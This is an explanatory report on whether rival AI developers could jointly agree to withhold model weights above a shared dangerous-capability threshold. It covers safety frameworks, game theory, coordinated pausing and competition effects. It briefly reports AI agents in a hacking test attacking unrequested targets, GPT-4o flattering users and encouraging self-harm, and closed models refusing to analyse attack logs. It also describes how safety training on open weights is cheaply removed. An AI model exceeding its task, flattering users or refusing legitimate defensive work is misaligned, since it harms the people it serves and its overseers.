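# Agreements among AI developers to withhold model weights above a shared capability threshold

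## Open weights and what a joint agreement to withhold them would be

In a joint withholding agreement, rival AI developers promise one another not to publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of dangerous capability. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without going through its developer. A common limit is of interest because published weights spread by copying, so one firm's caution achieves little if a competitor releases a model that can do the same things.

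No agreement of this kind existed in early December 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly, and none has appeared since. Many large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 made such frameworks common, but each company sets its own thresholds (Zhang, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). The accord that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026 concerns other matters. It is a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally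 binding' safety commitments*. A voluntary US scheme lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, but it reportedly covers only closed models (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

### What publication gives away

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and afterwards they hold nearly everything the model has learned. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). Developers release open weights by putting the file online for anyone to download, run and modify. The Wire China's *The AI issue America and China can cooperate on now* (2026) lists DeepSeek-v4, Kimi-K2.5,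 OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 as examples of open-weight models. Some releases fall in between, such as downloads for approved applicants only. Zhang nevertheless puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because until then the developer can still update filters, cut off access, watch how people use the model or shut it down.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate the difference between closed and open-weight models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If it had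 shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file but could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

Requests to a closed model normally pass through an interface that the provider controls, so the provider can check who its customers are and look for signs of misuse. A model running on a user's own hardware sends no data to its developer, so the developer cannot monitor how it is used. Developers also surround closed models with filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They can release these filters alongside open weights, but users can leave them switched off.

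Safety training does travel with the weights, since it consists of changes to them, but it is shallow. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on a small set of examples after the main run. According to earlier work by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and a little more fine-tuning revives them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Later attempts to harden models against harmful fine-tuning have not held up well either. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people could reverse such techniques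 with fewer than 100 examples. Researchers have also stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, though the provider can close such a service.

A partial exception is an ability the model never acquired, which is much harder to bring out by fine-tuning. Some developers therefore now remove dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, in one case using less than 1% of the computing that training took, though it also removed many harmless documents. They also report that a filtering attempt on gpt-oss did not work. There is less evidence for cybersecurity, because the knowledge that helps an attacker is so close to the knowledge that helps a defender. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, removed cyber-related data when it trained Kimi K3.1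 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the curbs. The curbed model still scored higher than its predecessor.

Open weights also have benefits. They let outside researchers study models close to the frontier, as happened with DeepSeek R1, and they let a hospital or a bank keep its data in-house. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose business relies on closed models, wrote in a July 2026 company statement that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and he opposed banning open-weight models as a category. An agreement to withhold weights would therefore need a way to identify the dangerous models.

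### Capability thresholds

The usual mechanism is a capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes this as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer takes a step it chose beforehand. At a lower threshold, the developer might restrict the model to verified users. At a higher one, it might keep the model from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

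Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, for example, it tested the model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the practical know-how that written instructions tend to leave out. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of a human expert's score. If a developer set its threshold at the expert's score, a model that reached it would count as able to stand in for an expert adviser, and the agreed step would follow. Because the scores are so close, moving the threshold by a few points could change whether that step applies to several leading models.

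For a closed model, the "then" part of the rule can be tighter filters or closer monitoring. These are imperfect because users find patterns of dialogue that "jailbreak" a model into ignoring its training. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024) raises this problem about chemical and biological weapons in particular. Anyone who downloads open weights can run the model without the provider's filters and monitoring. The developer can instead try to keep the ability out of the model during training, or it can decline to publish the weights.

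### Why one developer's restraint falls short

Suppose that developers A, B and C have each trained a model that can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. All three would prefer that no such model were public. If A withholds its weights and B publishes, attackers have the tool anyway, and A has given up the users and reputation a release would have brought. If B and C both withhold, A can have those users to itself by publishing. A therefore has a reason to publish no matter what the others do. B and C can reason the same way, so all three may publish, even though none of them wanted that outcome.

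This is a collective-action problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* uses the term for a closely related situation, in which companies cut short their work on safeguards for fear of falling behind competitors. An agreement would help by making each developer's restraint conditional on the others'.

Withholding weights is a harder collective action problem than most. A river gets somewhat cleaner if one of three factories stops polluting it, but if one of three developers with equivalent models publishes its weights, the public has the capability and the other two protect very little by withholding theirs. The release can also damage the other two developers' products, since attackers can use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

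The example assumes that A, B and C all want the model kept private. A developer who believes that wide access helps defenders more than attackers would be making a concession by agreeing, and the others would have to offer something in return.

### The terms an agreement would need

The parties would have to agree in writing on which ability to measure, which test to use, where to set the threshold, who judges, how long the limit lasts and what happens after a breach. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that settles several of these points for itself alone, and it gives a fair idea of what drafting an agreement would involve.

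DeepSeek assesses its models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company classifies a model separately in each area rather than by an overall ranking. This seems right, since a model with middling general scores could still be the best available at one dangerous task. Rival developers would probably find it easiest to agree on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, because nearly all published safety frameworks already set thresholds for them.

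The test has to examine the model as outsiders would have it. DeepSeek tests candidates for open release without the filters that protect its online service. A more demanding test would first fine-tune the model for the harmful task, as an attacker might. Even then, the result can be inconclusive. In February 2026, after extensive evaluation, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. An agreement therefore needs a default for doubtful cases. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model in its top tier unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety.

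The threshold is hard to set. DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other models. A model in the lowest tier is weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the area concerned, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. A model that matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but trails the leading closed models needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. A model that reaches the level of the leading closed models is in the top tier. Moonshot's stated aim is also relative, since it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

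A threshold set relative to the best openly available models makes sense for a company acting alone, because withholding what people can already download elsewhere protects nobody. Under an agreement, however, every stronger open release, even by a developer that never signed, raises the threshold and lets all members release stronger models. A fixed threshold, such as a set score on a particular test, avoids this, but members would have to keep withholding models long after equivalent ones were freely available.

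At DeepSeek, an internal ethics committee of at least seven members must approve any release in the top two tiers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full safety analysis for the top tier. Competitors would have little reason to trust a decision they could not check, so a joint agreement would need an outside assessor or some way for members to verify one another's results.

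The limit could last for a fixed period, until defenders have repaired the weaknesses that the model exploits, or until a safeguard passes an agreed test. It would add little delay unless it outlasted the existing lag between closed and open models, counting from when a capability first appears in a closed model. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months in mid-2026.

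The parties would first have to define a breach. The clearest case is openly publishing a forbidden model. A developer could also understate what its model can do, release the weights to so many "approved" applicants that a leak becomes likely, or publish a model just below the threshold that someone else then fine-tunes above it. Penalties might include expulsion, a payment, or the release of the other members from their own promises. These penalties can only deter breaches, because they can't undo the release of weights.

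### Arrangements that resemble one

Public debate in late 2026 has mostly concerned the pace of development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a single day in September. At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training, the main and most expensive stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). A pause of this sort restricts what a company builds, but the company can still publish the weights of every model it already has. A withholding agreement would let its members build as fast as they liked and sell access to their models, as long as they kept the weights to themselves.

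Staged access to a closed model also differs from a joint agreement to withhold weights. Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos to a limited set of trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences, and OpenAI did something similar with GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Both companies kept the weights to themselves and could expand, restrict or end access without needing a promise from each other.

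The hardest distinction is between an agreement and a series of similar decisions. Moonshot announced its limit on cyber capability in October 2026, and DeepSeek published its tiers in December. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, says that Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. These four Chinese developers made similar decisions, but each decided separately and can reverse its decision without breaking a promise to the others. The same report noted that DeepSeek's policy document was no longer on the company's website by 4 December, one day after it appeared. Its removal does not show that DeepSeek has abandoned the policy, but under an agreement the other members would at least be entitled to ask whether it had.

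This distinction has already reached the US courts, in a case about the pace of AI development rather than about weights. Four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' own public statements.

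## The case for a joint agreement

The argument for a joint withholding agreement has three premises: some models would do grave harm if anyone could download them, a developer that withholds such a model on its own mostly changes who publishes one first, and developers would accept a limit if they could count on their rivals to accept it too. Anyone who believes all three has good reason to want an agreement. But most of the people who argued for these premises were writing about the speed of AI development, and not all of their arguments apply to withholding weights.

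### How much harm published weights could do

Amodei used biology as his example in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights. A sufficiently capable model might help an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, but mounting a defence takes years even in the best case. He compares this defence to Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. If a developer published such a model, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day, but the attackers would need much less time to use it.

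Many companies doubt that openness is the danger. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, gathered 235 company signatures, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and outsiders may be unable to see them fail. They also argued that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. An incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month supports their case. During an internal test of hacking ability, a swarm of the company's AI agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack, including Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that the incident did not involve open weights.

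This shows that closed models can be dangerous, and supporters of an agreement can accept that. Their limit would apply only to models above the threshold, and most of the benefits the signatories describe come from models below it. The letter is more persuasive about hacking than about biology. Defenders can use a published model to find and fix software flaws, but wider access to the weights would do little to shorten a vaccine trial.

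The lag between closed and open models raises another doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. It concludes that if the large companies learned to control their own systems, the threat of an AI takeover from open weights would be limited. That seems reasonable, since stronger systems could hold weaker ones in check. But a six-month lead is less reassuring against a virus, because Amodei expects a defence to take years.

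Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to determine whether open models pose more risk. He does not conclude that developers should agree to withhold weights.

### Whether one firm's restraint is enough

The Anthropic Institute, a part of Anthropic that publishes on AI's effects on society, accepted in mid-2026 that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Felstead (2026) quotes this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and adds the example of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which called for all laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

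The problem is even clearer with weights. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the leading US models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). A US developer that withheld the weights of a similar model the following week would have kept very little from the public. Anthropic made a similar argument in June about a US export-control order that led it to switch off two of its models worldwide. The Next Web reports that the company called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The argument also counts against an agreement that leaves out some capable developers.

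David Sacks, an investor who formerly advised President Trump on AI, thinks laboratories are exaggerating their dependence on one another. He wrote in September that if their unreleased models frighten them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his argument that caution is good business, because a company whose product enables a serious cyberattack faces enormous liability and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. Some evidence supports him. In August OpenAI said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, without making this conditional on what anyone else did.

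Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, had already examined this argument. The three, who then worked at OpenAI, agree that customers, courts and regulators usually give companies reasons to make safe products, and they think this is why drug companies do not compete by cutting back on safety. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Publishing the weights probably weakens liability further, since a victim would have to connect an attack to a file that strangers had copied and altered.

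In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a better reason for acting alone. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, wins recruits and customers because of it, and so pushes its competitors to follow. In September, for example, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI made the same promise within hours. However, providing desks and laptops for evaluators costs little compared with giving up the release of a leading model. Moonshot and DeepSeek both announced limits on their own releases that autumn, but there is no clear evidence that the first decision caused the second.

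### When rivals can cooperate

Askell and colleagues treat careful development as a game in which each company either cooperates or defects. In the case of weights, cooperating means withholding a dangerous model and defecting means publishing it. For one of two developers, let *a* be the value of the outcome in which both withhold, *b* the value of withholding alone, *c* the value of publishing alone and *d* the value of the outcome in which both publish. If the developer thinks its rival will withhold with probability *p*, withholding is the better choice when

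*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 if both withhold their weights and 1 if both publish. If only one publishes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A developer that thinks its rival will withhold with probability *p* expects 3*p* from withholding and 3*p* + 1 from publishing, so it publishes whatever *p* is. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. If they sign an agreement that imposes a penalty of 2 on a developer that publishes alone, the payoff from doing so falls to 2, and withholding becomes the better choice when *p* is above one half. The agreement could also free each developer to publish as soon as the other has. If that raises the payoff from withholding alone to 0.5, *p* only needs to be above one third. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why supporters want an agreement with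 terms and penalties, even though a general appeal for restraint would be easier to obtain.

The paper identifies five conditions that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a term of this inequality. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust each other (a higher *p*), gain more from joint restraint (a higher *a*), lose less when others fail to reciprocate (a higher *b*), gain less from cheating (a lower *c*) and suffer more when everybody defects (a lower *d*). To create these conditions, Askell and colleagues recommend correcting mistaken beliefs about how far the companies' interests conflict, working together on research and engineering problems, increasing outside oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to safety standards.

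Several features of weight release make cooperation harder. The paper predicts that close competition will aggravate the problem, because a company that is level with its rivals gains more by cheating. Kimi K3 showed how close the competition had become. The paper also predicts that cooperation will be easier in repeated games than in single ones, because players who will meet again can punish a defector. But one release of weights may be enough to cause the harm, in which case later punishment would come too late. The paper also says that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a game played once.

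The developers also have different amounts at stake. Askell and colleagues stress that companies which cooperate on safety can still compete in everything else. This is easy for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and would not have to change what it does now. Moonshot competes partly by publishing its weights, so the agreement would restrict how it competes. It might be worse off when both withhold than when both publish. Askell and colleagues allow for such cases. If joint restraint creates more value overall but leaves one party worse off, the others can compensate it, and a bargain is still possible.

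The authors acknowledge that the model is simple. Real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may defect by accident, and may disagree about whether one of them has kept a promise. It also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which the authors say may not be true of AI. If people who use open models switch easily to the next good one, a developer loses little by waiting and hardly needs an agreement.

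### Coordinated pausing, adapted to weights

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a procedure they call coordinated pausing, in which developers jointly halt the development of models. Felstead considers it the most developed proposal of its kind. Each of its steps also has a counterpart for releasing weights.

| Step | Coordinated pausing | A version for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. | Evaluators test the model as outsiders would have it, without filters and after harmful fine-tuning. |
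| Stop | If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it. | The developer keeps the weights private but can go on training the model and selling access to it. |
| Notify | Other developers hear of the failure and pause development of similar models. | Other developers hear of the failure and hold back the weights of similar models. |
| Repair | Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce it. | The developer tries to remove the capability, or defenders use the time to prepare. |
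| Resume | Work restarts once the model meets defined safety thresholds. | The developer publishes once a new test puts the model below the threshold. |

An agreement on weights costs its members less, because a developer that fails the test can still earn money from the model. This is probably the best practical argument for starting with weights.

But notification works less well. Suppose developer A publishes a model in March and developer B's similar model fails the test in April. Under the original scheme, A would stop work when notified, but here A's weights would already be on thousands of computers. Every member would therefore have to test before every release, and notices would help only with models that were still private. Competitors would also learn from the notices how far B had got. And B might wait a long time for permission to publish, since it could not rely on filters to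 pass the new test.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of the scheme, which differ in how firmly they bind the laboratories. In the voluntary version, each laboratory decides whether to pause, under pressure from the public. The release policies of DeepSeek and Moonshot are already close to this version. In an intermediate version, each laboratory signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. In a firmer version, the laboratories make a formal agreement with each other. According to Felstead, the legal risk under US antitrust law grows with the commitment.

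Under the auditor version of a weights agreement, unlike the voluntary one, a developer could rely on the auditor instead of trusting a rival's test results or showing the rival its own model. This raises *p* in the inequality without requiring the rivals to like or understand one another. It works only if the auditor has enough access to catch a developer that understates what its model can do.

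### What the laboratories offered in 2026

Until 2026, the claim that companies would hold back if their rivals did was mostly theoretical. That year, the Anthropic Institute made a conditional offer in an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. The Institute discussed a pause by one developer alone, and also wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause for a time if the other leading developers did so too and outsiders could verify it. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The offer is weaker than a promise, but it has the conditional form that a joint agreement needs.

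On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not commit their employers to slow down. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his researchers had helped shape the letter, and he wanted government, rather than any single company, to hold the tools and make the decisions.

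The public exchange on 12 September went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who check its safety practices from within. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could talk about safety, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Governments would only have to permit the talks, not join them.

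The replies came within nine hours and endorsed different things. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, but he did not join the request for a waiver. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed to "the right path forward" and that the details needed work, as Berkowitz recorded. Of the three, only Altman accepted a specific obligation, which a company can carry out alone. The exchange is now the subject of the consumers' lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI.

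None of the three men mentioned open weights in these replies, and Amodei's three steps set no limit on publishing them, but some readers saw one anyway. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya complaining that Amodei "makes the case to stop open source". But in a post on X archived by The Code, a writer on Anthropic's side explained that the company's preferred form of pacing would slow only the very best models and leave developers who are catching up free to continue, including those that publish weights. A withholding agreement could easily do the reverse, by leaving the leading closed laboratories free to build while stopping their open-weight competitors from publishing.

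These events make it more believable that laboratories would accept some shared limit, but they are little evidence that the limit would cover weights. In the July letter, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft all urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. A company could sign that letter and still favour a narrow private agreement, but none of the four has proposed one. In November Amodei wrote that he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he set out principles for legislation. Development would continue under a limit on weights, so his view does not rule one out, but it makes the Institute's conditional offer weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sign.

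Biology may be the most promising place to start. Amodei told governments that the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He said shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. Developers who could not agree on how fast to build AI might still agree not to publish a model that helps an amateur make a virus.

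### From shared interest to agreement

Someone can accept all three premises and still reject an agreement between companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei is probably sincere, but argues that an industry cannot police itself. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the laboratory's own staff earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn as much, the money is likely to come from funders with a stake in the laboratory. He expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

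Karpf was writing about pace, but his objection applies at least as strongly to weights, because a withholding agreement would depend on somebody's judgment that a model is too dangerous to publish. The auditor in the intermediate version of coordinated pausing would be in the position he describes. Supporters can reply that the alternative, for now, is a set of policies that each company can change by itself, and that even an imperfect auditor would make it harder to understate a model's abilities. Askell and colleagues only partly support this reply. They regard self-regulation as a possible answer to the race, but they note that the US nuclear operators' scheme may have worked better than the chemical industry's because a government regulator could monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

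## The case that an agreement would entrench the leading firms

Another objection to a withholding agreement is that it would harm competition, even if auditors judged every model correctly. A developer that sells access to a closed model could sign without changing its business, while one that attracts users by publishing its weights would lose its best product. If closed developers set the threshold, they could stop rivals from publishing their strongest models while sincerely believing that safety required it.

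Sacks made a version of this charge in September, in his reply to Amodei's essay on pacing. In a post quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), he accused the laboratories of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to keep competitors out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the policy adviser Eric Miller, compares regulatory capture to makers of branded medicines designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug ever reaches the market. The comparison suits open weights, which are also cheap partly because many suppliers can offer the same product.

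Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy site ProMarket, examined an existing coalition, whereas Sacks and Miller had regulation and a slowdown in mind. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to Mythos on condition that they used it only to find and fix security flaws. The members also share technical information and best practices. Singh warns that the project could become "a front for an illegal cartel". Google can secure its browser before smaller rivals do, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms do not. She adds that AI companies have raised false alarms before. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it feared never appeared.

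Glasswing restricts access to a closed model and has no rule about weights, but Singh's concern about it also applies to a withholding agreement. She wants a government review to make sure that the coalition's best practices do not become industry standards that keep other companies out. Nobody could force an open-weight developer to sign a withholding agreement, which weakens the charge of entrenchment, but an agreement could still restrict developers that did not sign. Cloud companies might refuse to host their models above the agreed threshold, large customers might avoid those models, or a government might copy the threshold into law.

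### What open models do to prices

When a developer publishes weights, any company with suitable chips can host the model and sell access to it. Competition between hosts keeps the price close to the cost of renting the chips, as Taboga (2026) points out in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Under a withholding agreement, the developer could still compete by selling access itself, but there would be no rival hosts to limit what it could charge.

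DeepSeek R1 is the best-known example. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1, a model of similar ability in mathematics and science. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes this 96% discount as evidence that OpenAI's higher price reflected market power rather than cost. Yet R1 did not bring the prices of the leading models down to its level. Du's figure for models of this type was back at $10 in the next quarter.

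Du finds a similar pattern from 2020 to 2026. The price of the cheapest models halved about every 1.1 years and the price of mid-priced models about every 1.55 years, but the most expensive models showed almost no steady decline. Prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek released an open-weight model at $0.14 per million tokens. But in the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed model that offered the performance of its $30 predecessor for $5. Du compiled the 62 price records by hand and does not separate the effect of open releases from the effects of closed competitors or better software.

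An open-weight model near the frontier may not be especially cheap either. Taboga compares what it cost to run one standard set of tests on several models in July 2026. Kimi K3 cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, cost $712, and Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's company, cost $640. An agreement that covered Kimi K3 but not GLM-5.2 would therefore have preserved a good deal of price competition, some of it from closed models.

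The evidence that open models take business is stronger. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, closed models handled about 80% of tokens in mid-2025, even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading US laboratories handled only 23%. The two figures are not directly comparable, and OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. The leading laboratories also lost share while their volume on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold in eighteen months, because the market grew even faster.

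New companies have also entered the market. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. DeepSeek published its weights throughout, but it charged very little for its own service, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of its rise came from openness.

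Investors seemed to think that Kimi K3 threatened other young laboratories more than it threatened the leaders. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 35.1% and 17.1%, while futures tied to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga argues that the leaders fell less because customers buy a service and not just a model, and the large US companies have the distribution, the integrations with customers' software and the contracts that smaller laboratories lack. Some of these falls may have had other causes, since chip stocks and the war with Iran were moving markets on the same days. Moonshot had also announced the weights but not yet published them, so investors may have been reacting to a new competitor as much as to an open one.

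If Taboga is right that open models have not taken the leading firms' most profitable customers, those firms would gain less from a withholding agreement than their critics suppose. But the advantages that keep those customers also make the leaders hard to displace, and cheap models that anyone can host are among the few things that have moved much business away from them. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

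### Dependence on a few suppliers

A customer who downloads weights can keep using them whatever happens to the developer. Users of closed models can lose access, as they did in June 2026 when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that the British government later began to assess what losing access to US models would cost the country's consumers and businesses.

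OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused, for security reasons, to analyse the logs of the attack, so the company used open models on its own machines. A withholding agreement would not have removed those models, but a defender facing a stronger attacker might need a model above the threshold and would then have to ask a closed developer for access.

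The agreement would also burden some developers more than others. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A developer in that position can still reach customers by publishing the weights so that other companies can host the model. Publishing the weights also helps Moonshot with foreign businesses that will not send confidential data to a Chinese company, because they can run the model themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have much less need to publish weights for either reason.

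Two theoretical papers describe the effect on customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as lowering the cost of adapting a model to a particular use, which implies that companies building products on a withheld model would pay more to reach the same quality. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider bargaining with business customers. In its model, an open-weight alternative strengthens the customers' position if talks fail but does not change how much the provider invests in safety. On those assumptions, removing the open model would shift money from customers to the provider without making the provider's model safer. The result covers only the provider's investment and leaves out attacks by people who download the weights, which are the main reason for withholding them.

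### Testing costs and the choice of threshold

Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person startup could not cope with complicated rules. He gives no figure for the cost. His argument seems weaker when applied to a withholding agreement, because few ten-person startups train models near the frontier. Moonshot, which does train such models, was reportedly seeking a stock-market valuation of about $30 billion in July. Small companies are more likely to suffer as users of open models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, called a ban on open models an "existential threat" to hundreds of companies that use them, as quoted in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026).

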